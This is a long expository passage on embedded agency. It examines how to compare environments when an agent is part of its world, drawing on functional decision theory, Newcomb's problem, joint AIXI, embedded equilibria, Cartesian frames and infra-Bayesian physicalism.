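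Functional decision theory requires an agent to imagine that its decision function returns a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider having the agent imagine that it uses a different decision function, which would be closer to varying its policy. The difficulty remains because the predictor has examined the agent's actual function, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor responding as if that function behaved like the other one. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of these counterfactuals the main drawback of their theory. But they consider the problem technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. Two years later, Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical counterfactuals as an open problem.

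### Policies the agent could not have

A ten-round game with two actions and two observations per round has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies. A device with 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so even if it followed a different policy from every starting state, it could follow at most one in 2²³ (about 8.4 million) of these policies. The memory needed to store any given policy roughly doubles with each added round, and reaches about 140 terabytes at 50 rounds.

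An embedded agent can't escape such limits by growing, because the world that contains it always has more capacity than it does. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) represent the agent as an automaton, a device with finitely many internal states, which a larger computation simulates as part of itself.

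In ordinary environments this objection is weak, because comparing two environments under a single full-support policy is enough to tell whether they are the same, and a device can follow such a policy by tossing a coin in every round. A device without a coin can instead check that the environments agree under every fixed action sequence. There are only 1,024 sequences for ten rounds, and each takes ten bits to store, so the device would need many runs but little memory.

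The objection matters when the environment reads the policy, because it can then respond differently to each one. Suppose two judges read a player's policy. The first gives every player a reward of 1, and the second gives a reward of 1 only if the policy fits into 1,000 bits. A player with a 1,000-bit memory will never find a difference between the judges, even though they are not equivalent when compared under all policies.

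We could define sameness relative to the policies that a particular device can follow. That would lose nothing for that device, but which environments count as the same would then depend on the hardware. An engineer deciding whether to double the device's memory would need to know that one of the judges stops rewarding larger policies.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a decision problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor fills the box for anyone who will one-box, whatever their reasons. A problem in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 only to followers of a particular decision theory is unfair.

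Yudkowsky and Soares use the notion of fairness to answer critics of one-boxing. By their account, Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis held that Newcomblike problems unfairly punish rational agents, and James Joyce held that the predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor could reward a bad decision rule, for example by paying only agents who always choose the action that comes first in the alphabet. They reply that Newcomb's predictor responds to what agents choose, not to how they choose it. A two-boxer can accept this and still think that the predictor rewards the wrong choice, so fairness doesn't settle which choice is rational. For comparing environments, however, it only matters whether the response depends on anything besides the policy.

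Even that is hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that contains a copy of an agent called Fiona. Any player who takes the same action as the copy loses. Each player's payoff depends only on their own action, but Fiona always loses because she acts as her copy does, while other agents may win. The game seems unfair to Fiona, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no principled way to turn it into a game that is equally unfair to another agent.

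The phrase "at hand" also causes difficulties. A scenario in which a mind reader pays people for what they would do in Newcomb's problem doesn't meet the definition, because Newcomb's problem is not the problem they are facing. If we treat the two as parts of one larger problem, the payment depends only on the policy, and the scenario meets the definition. Counterfactual mugging is similar, since the player receives a payment after heads for what they would do after tails.

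The premise clearly fails when the environment can read the agent's program, as in the example from Alexander and colleagues that rewards an agent for acting like a copy of itself with half the learning rate. The reward is 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. Consider two programs with a learning rate of 0.1:

- Constant always presses A.
- Conditional presses A if its learning rate is at least 0.1, and B otherwise.

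Constant and Conditional both press A after every possible history, so they have the same policy. The half-rate copy of Constant also presses A, but the half-rate copy of Conditional presses B. Constant therefore gets 1 in every round, while Conditional gets −1.

No function from policies to payoffs can describe this environment, so a test of whether two environments are the same has to compare them under every program, not just one program for each policy. It may also have to take into account the computer running the program. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat, with some actions requiring more computation than others. Two programs with the same policy could produce different amounts of heat, and so could one program on two computers.

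To predict an agent's rewards in these environments, a policy must also cover histories the agent can never reach. Alexander and colleagues describe a "reality check", which makes an agent repeat one fixed action if its history contains an action it would never have taken. An agent's real history never contains such an action, so the modified agent acts just as the original would in every ordinary environment. In the environment that rewards an agent for acting as if all its rewards so far had been zero, the history with zeroed rewards will almost certainly come to include an action that a Q-learner would not have taken after seeing only zero rewards. The modified learner would repeat its fixed action after that history, so from then on the environment simply rewards that action, which is easy to learn. The original and modified learners can therefore earn different rewards even though they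 act alike on every history they can reach.

The natural reply is to restrict the test to environments that respond the same way to all programs with the same policy. Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and counterfactual mugging all qualify if the predictor looks only at what the agent would do. The restriction is reasonable for a thought experiment, where we can stipulate what the predictor reads, but it is an approximation for a real agent, whose computations use power and give off heat.

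### When the world changes the agent

A learning agent doesn't violate the last premise, because a policy is a rule for responding to whole histories, which can include learning from them. The problem is changes to the agent that bypass its observations. AIXI's environment can't overwrite its policy, but Wyeth and Hutter note that a real agent's computations are subject to the laws of physics.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats an agent's sensors, policy and actuators as part of the environment's state, so the environment can change how any of them works. An agent might need some resource to keep its eyesight sharp, or it might grow or lose limbs. The sets of possible observations and actions would then change during the history, whereas the standard test takes them as given.

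Suppose the first press of B at the two-button machine has a 10% chance of sending a surge through the player's circuits that replaces its program with "always press A". A player that starts with "always press B" will press B and then A 10% of the time, although its policy gives that sequence a probability of zero. Dividing each history's probability by the policy's factors no longer recovers an ordinary environment, because the quotients for the sequence BB add up to 0.9 over all possible payouts instead of 1.

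We can repair the test by treating the surge as part of the environment's response and applying the test to every program the player might start with. The choice of program then becomes a single action, which has the same drawbacks as treating the choice of policy as a single action.

The boundary can also be in the wrong place from the start. Soares and Fallenstein describe a genetic algorithm by Bird and Layzell (2002) that would have evolved an oscillating circuit if run on a simulated circuit board. On real hardware, it instead used the tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. Anyone listing the circuit's possible observations beforehand would probably have left out radio signals.

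Lewandowski and colleagues give a condition under which an embedded agent has a clean boundary. Their example world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a finite group of cells, with separate cells for its input, output and internal state. It has a clean boundary if, for some number of steps, the outside cells that determine what happens to its internal state are exactly its input cells. The agent is then equivalent to a policy with memory acting on an ordinary, partly hidden process, so the Cartesian assumption follows from the way the world works.

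This condition is hard to meet because each cell affects a wider area with every step. In the Game of Life, a cell's colour one step ahead depends on a block of 9 cells, and its colour two steps ahead on a block of 25. If a cell outside the input can affect the internal state, the world can change the agent's memory without the agent observing anything.

Wyeth and Hutter describe two theories that drop parts of the premise. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. A proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in its most extreme version, treats the agent as just a collection of bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter think this version may capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

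### The modeller's defence

A modeller can reply that the test is meant for modellers, not for the agent. Someone comparing two models of a building can try different thermostat rules in each and compare the resulting temperatures. The thermostat doesn't need to be able to follow all these rules, or to consider what would happen if it did.

From this position, the five-and-ten problem is easy to solve. The modeller replaces the agent's program in the world with "take the 10", and the payoff is 10. With "take the 5", the payoff is 5. These are different programs in different runs, so nobody has to imagine a fixed program returning something it doesn't return. The defence therefore preserves the premise that there is a fact about policies the agent doesn't have. It also preserves the premise that every policy is available, since a model can contain a larger computer than the agent's own.

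This defence preserves only part of the premise that the world stays fixed, because the modeller has to decide what to replace. Suppose two identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma and both originally cooperate. If the modeller replaces one program, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the modeller replaces both, defecting earns 1 and cooperating still earns 2. The test is well defined either way, but the defence gives no reason to prefer either version. Approximate copies are even harder to handle. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent's control over a similar agent should drop sharply as the two become less alike, but they don't know how this would work.

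The other two premises are still unresolved. If the world's response depends on the agent's code or heat, the modeller has to insert programs or whole machines, and the results for one may not hold for another with the same policy. If the world can overwrite the agent, the inserted policy may not last until the end of the run. The modeller also can't determine where the agent ends just by being outside the world.

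Demski and Garrabrant have a deeper objection. We can try out different agents only after dividing the world into an agent and everything else, and they consider this division most of the work. An embedded agent can't adopt the modeller's position because it can't observe how the world would respond to each of its possible policies. So the defence makes sense of the test for a researcher who compares simulated worlds, but not for an agent that has to choose within one.

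People nevertheless seem to manage such choices. Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone who knows they will take the $10 may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5, and may think they would have to be blind to do it. That person still sees that taking the $5 would be worse, and takes the $10.

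## Ways to compare environments without ranging over all policies

The modeller's defence justifies the all-policies test only for someone outside the world who can swap one agent for another. Several proposals require less. We can use a smaller set of policies, or drop the policy and compare probability distributions over both actions and observations. More radically, we can start with a description of the whole world and then recover the agent's choices from it. Newcomb's problem, with 5 in the transparent box and up to 10 in the opaque one, shows what each approach can distinguish.

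### Only the policies the agent could have

The smallest change to the standard test is to apply it only to a class of policies that the agent could follow. Enlarging the class can distinguish environments that previously counted as the same, but any environments that already differed will still differ.

Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem can randomise only by tossing a fair coin once, so the player's probability of one-boxing, p, must be 0, 1/2 or 1. Two predictors can each read p. The linear predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, and the curved predictor fills it with probability 3p² − 2p³.

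| p | Linear: chance of a full box | Curved: chance of a full box | Linear: average payoff | Curved: average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 6.25 | 5.31 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 8.75 | 9.69 |
| 7/8 | 0.875 | 0.96 | 9.38 | 10.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The player with one toss gets the same histories from both predictors. A player with two tosses can one-box a quarter of the time, which is enough to tell the predictors apart. With three tosses, the difference starts to affect the choice of policy, because the player can now one-box seven times out of eight, which does better against the curved predictor than always one-boxing. No fixed number of tosses can distinguish the linear predictor from every other, because some predictor will match it at every probability the player can produce and differ in between.

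Whether two environments count as the same now depends on how finely the agent can randomise, just as it depended on memory for the player with 1,000 bits. It also still depends on what would happen under the two policies the agent doesn't follow. That dependence disappears if the class is reduced to the agent's actual policy, because two environments then count as the same whenever they produce the same histories under that policy.

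Lewandowski and colleagues describe an automaton with a clean boundary. The surrounding computation is an ordinary environment that the automaton only partly observes, so the earlier results about ordinary environments apply to this automaton for the policies that fit in its finite memory.

This helps less in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a predictor inspected the automaton's cells before the history began, and its notes are now stored elsewhere in the computation. The notes are part of the hidden starting state, which stays fixed when we vary the policy, so two-boxing does better. To get the one-boxer's comparison, we would have to restart the world with a different automaton and let the predictor inspect that one, so each automaton would face a different ordinary environment.

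### One distribution over actions and observations

Meulemans and colleagues define a universe as a probability distribution over whole histories, which include the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Two worlds compared as universes are the same when every history has the same probability in both. This comparison doesn't vary the policy, so we don't have to decide what to hold fixed when the policy changes.

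The drawback is that responses to actions of probability zero are undefined, as they were for the agent certain to take the $5 bill. A committed one-boxer in Newcomb's problem has a universe with a single history, "one-box, get 10", which doesn't specify what would happen after two-boxing. A slot machine that pays 10 for the first lever gives this player the same universe, whether the second lever pays 5 or 1,000.

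An agent that is unsure which universe it lives in can do better, because its actions are evidence about which one it is in. Suppose a player gives equal probability to two universes, one where the player one-boxes 99% of the time and the opaque box is full, and one where the player two-boxes 99% of the time and the box is empty. Updating on one-boxing gives an expected payoff of 9.9, while updating on two-boxing gives 5.1. A player who thought the policy and the box were independent would expect 5 from one-boxing and 10 from two-boxing.

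Meulemans and colleagues measure this link as the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of a universe divided by the product of the separate probabilities of its policy and its environment. In the example the ratio is 1/2 ÷ (1/2 · 1/2) = 2, so the link is one bit. If the ratio is 1 for every universe, the agent behaves like a Bayesian agent that treats itself as separate from its environment. The researchers expect links to be common, since AI systems may share a base model, organisms share genes, and unrelated agents may find similar solutions to similar tasks. A world with two copies of one agent also has a shorter description than a world with two different agents, so a prior that favours simplicity gives more weight to linked worlds.

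To choose a policy, however, the agent must still consider all of them. It replaces its predicted actions with a policy, keeps its predictions of percepts given actions, and looks for the policy with the highest value. It therefore needs to predict percepts for every action after every history. Meulemans and colleagues ensure that it can by requiring its overall distribution to give every history a positive probability. Adding one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

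That makes the predictions well defined but not informative. Suppose a player is almost certain of one-boxing and getting 10, and puts the small remaining probability ε on some other universe. The prediction for two-boxing then comes entirely from that other universe, however small ε is. Two-boxing is worth 5 if two-boxers find an empty box there and 15 if they find a full one, so the player should one-box in the first case and two-box in the second. As ε shrinks to zero, the difference between what the player expects to see in the two cases disappears. Meulemans and colleagues call such a limit a conditional completion. It adds information that the distribution over histories does not contain.

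#### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that treats its actions this way. Ordinary AIXI takes its own actions as given. Joint AIXI instead uses one universal mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so each action shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it. They call the rule somewhat short-sighted because it conditions on one action at a time and not on the actions the agent intends to take later.

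The negative result concerns a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that the joint mixture gives to the correct rewards so far falls towards zero. AIXI's own mixture never gives them less than a fixed positive probability, because this environment is one of its hypotheses and predicts every reward. No program can generate these action sequences, and the joint mixture has to account for the actions as well as the rewards.

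The universal mixture learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are, if we rescale its probabilities for the next symbol at every step so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with randomness, such as a fallible predictor, but this is an open question. It is also unknown how well joint AIXI would do when it chooses its own actions, because its policy may never produce the problematic sequences.

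They mention an alternative that extracts an environment from each hypothesis before mixing, and reweights the hypotheses only by how well they predict percepts. Applied to the two universes above, this gives a full box with probability 1/2 whatever the player does, so the player two-boxes. If we replace the two universes with a single one that first draws one of them at random, the distribution over histories is the same, but the environment extracted from it has a full box for 99% of one-boxers, so the player one-boxes. Under this alternative, the choice therefore depends on how we divide the joint distribution into hypotheses, as well as on the distribution itself.

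#### What the agents settle on

The universe that contains joint AIXI is too hard to compute to be among the agent's hypotheses, as is a world that contains a second AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can query, so those hypotheses can include universes containing agents that use the predictor. If the actual universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth with probability 1. But the actual universe depends on the agent, since a different prior can lead to different actions and hence to a different universe.

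Two notions of equilibrium describe the behaviour of several such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own distribution and completion, and its predictions match what happens. In an embedded equilibrium, the completions all come from one commonly known distribution over the allowed universes, for instance those in which twins act alike. In the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, an agent that sees mutual defection as the only alternative to mutual cooperation compares a payoff of 1 for defecting with 2 for cooperating, and cooperates. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium in both senses, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, where a player who deviates takes the other's move as fixed.

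Agents can also learn to cooperate. Suppose two identical agents play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to the other being a copy of itself, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a common prior. Because the agents are identical, they always make the same move, and each match is evidence that the other is a copy. With the payoffs of the earlier dilemma, cooperating becomes better once an agent thinks the other is more likely than not a copy. If α = 0.2, this happens when the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far falls below 0.25. Both agents then cooperate forever. If the prior assigns at least 0.25 to policies that never stop defecting against a defector, the agents never start cooperating.

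These results cover games in which the agents know their own payoffs and see every move. In general environments, where the rewards also have to be learned, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. A player who always pulls the lever worth 5 may believe that the other lever is worth nothing, and will never see evidence against this. The more demanding notion avoids this only because someone supplies a distribution for what the player never observes.

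An agent may cooperate because it thinks the other player is a copy of itself, or because it wrongly thinks the environment imitates whatever move it makes. Both beliefs can give the same predictions for every action, so in general environments we can't tell which one the agent holds by comparing those predictions.

### Starting from the world and drawing the boundary afterwards

A universe is still divided into actions and percepts. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) instead begins with a set of possible worlds and treats the boundary between agent and environment as one of many ways to divide that set. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set of worlds W as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that maps each option a and environment e to a world a · e. If A and E are finite,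 the frame can be written as a table.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box with either coins or notes.

| | Full of coins | Full of notes | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 15 | 15 | 5 |

Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their tables match, up to relabelling, once we merge all duplicate rows and columns. If a world records only how much the player gets, the first two columns of the two-by-three table are duplicates, and merging them leaves the usual two-by-two table, so the two tables are equivalent. If a world also records whether the player goes home with coins or notes, those two columns differ and have to stay separate.

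This test has the same form as the one it might replace, because two columns are duplicates only if they agree for every option in the frame. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver choosing between routes. The seaside road is worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, the highway is always worth 5, and a country road is always worth 6. A driver who commits to avoiding the seaside road deletes that row. The columns for the three kinds of weather are then identical and collapse into one, as the two predictors did for the player with a single coin toss.

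Frames add a precise way to compare different boundaries between agent and environment. The operations in the paper can move part of an agent into the environment, as when we switch from a team's point of view to one player's. In Newcomb's problem, the two-by-two table includes worlds in which the player gets 15 or 0, which can't happen if the predictor is perfect. If we leave them out, the frame has a single column, with 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. The two tables aren't equivalent, and much of the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers is about which one describes the player's situation. The theory gives no reason to prefer either. Garrabrant presents it as an account of what agents could do, leaving aside what they should do.

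The choice of frame affects what counts as an observation. In Garrabrant's terms, an agent controls a fact if one of its options guarantees the fact and another guarantees its opposite. The agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it has a third that leads to the same world as the first if the fact holds in the resulting world, and to the same world as the second if it doesn't. Garrabrant proves that an agent can't both control and observe the same fact if there is at least one possible environment.

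Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor can again be written as a frame with one column. Policies that take only the large box on seeing it full lead to a full box, and the others lead to an empty one, so the player controls whether the box is full. By the theorem, the player therefore doesn't observe whether it is full, even though the player can see inside. Observing this would require an option that leads to the same world as "always take both" if the box is full, and to the same world as "always take one" if it is empty. No option can do this, because "always take both" leads to an empty box and "always take one" leads to a full one.

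The framework has two limitations for our purposes. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities over environments to future work, so a frame can't yet express how often the box is full for a player who tosses a coin. The framework also takes it as basic that the agent can choose freely among its options, which is doubtful for embedded agents. The Alignment Newsletter's summary fairly calls the theory a paradigm, since it helps us reason about a boundary once we have proposed one but isn't a method for finding agents in a world.

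### Hypotheses with no place for actions

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, removes the set of options as well. Wyeth and Hutter count it among the more extreme departures from AIXI's framework. Its hypotheses describe what programs output and what happens physically, and they don't represent actions or observations separately. The agent's own program is one of these programs, and the agent can be uncertain about its output even though that output is mathematically fixed.

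For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the hypothesis pairs the output "one-box" with a payoff of 10 and the output "two-box" with a payoff of 5. The prediction changes with the action because both depend on the program's output, so the agent never compares 10 with the 15 it would get by two-boxing when the predictor expected one-boxing.

The theory also needs a rule for deciding which programs a physical world runs. Roughly, a world runs a program if a different output from the program would have required a different history of the world. For example, a world runs a program if it contains a lamp that is green when the program outputs 1 and red when it outputs 0. If the lamp would be green either way, the lamp gives no reason to say that the world runs the program. Kosoy uses a construction called the bridge transform to determine which programs run, and the agent's preferences are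 about which computations run and what they output.

Two worlds count as the same here if they allow the same combinations of outputs and physical histories. If the histories record only the action and the money, Newcomb's problem and the slot machine with payoffs of 10 and 5 are the same, as they were for deterministic policies, but they differ if the histories also record a prediction.

Alexander Appel's essay *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs* (2021) connects such third-person hypotheses with first-person ones, which take a policy and return beliefs about what the agent will see. We convert a first-person hypothesis into a third-person one by combining the beliefs for every policy into one hypothesis, without saying how likely each policy is. To convert back, the agent updates on having a particular policy.

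How much is preserved in translating to a third-person hypothesis and back depends on whether the hypothesis records the policy. If it records only histories, Transparent Newcomb again ends in the tie that Nirvana, the infinite reward for contradicting a prediction, could not break. The tie returns because a player who sees an empty box and takes both boxes could be following either of the tied policies.

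One objection to Kosoy's framework is that it requires preferences to be monotonic, which means that the agent can't prefer that a computation not run. Someone who thinks it would be better for a simulated mind in agony not to exist can't express that view directly. Kosoy acknowledges this consequence, and many people would regard it as a reason to change the framework. A practical objection is that the theory describes an ideal agent that reasons about the outputs of all programs, and there is no efficient algorithm for doing so.

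A more basic difficulty is that the agent, though it no longer ranges over policies that someone could give it, still ranges over every output its program might have, including all those the program doesn't produce. The hypothesis has to pair each output with a physical history, but experience tests only the pairing for the actual output. In the five-and-ten problem, a hypothesis that pairs "take the 10" with a payoff of 0 is consistent with everything that an agent who takes the 5 will ever see.
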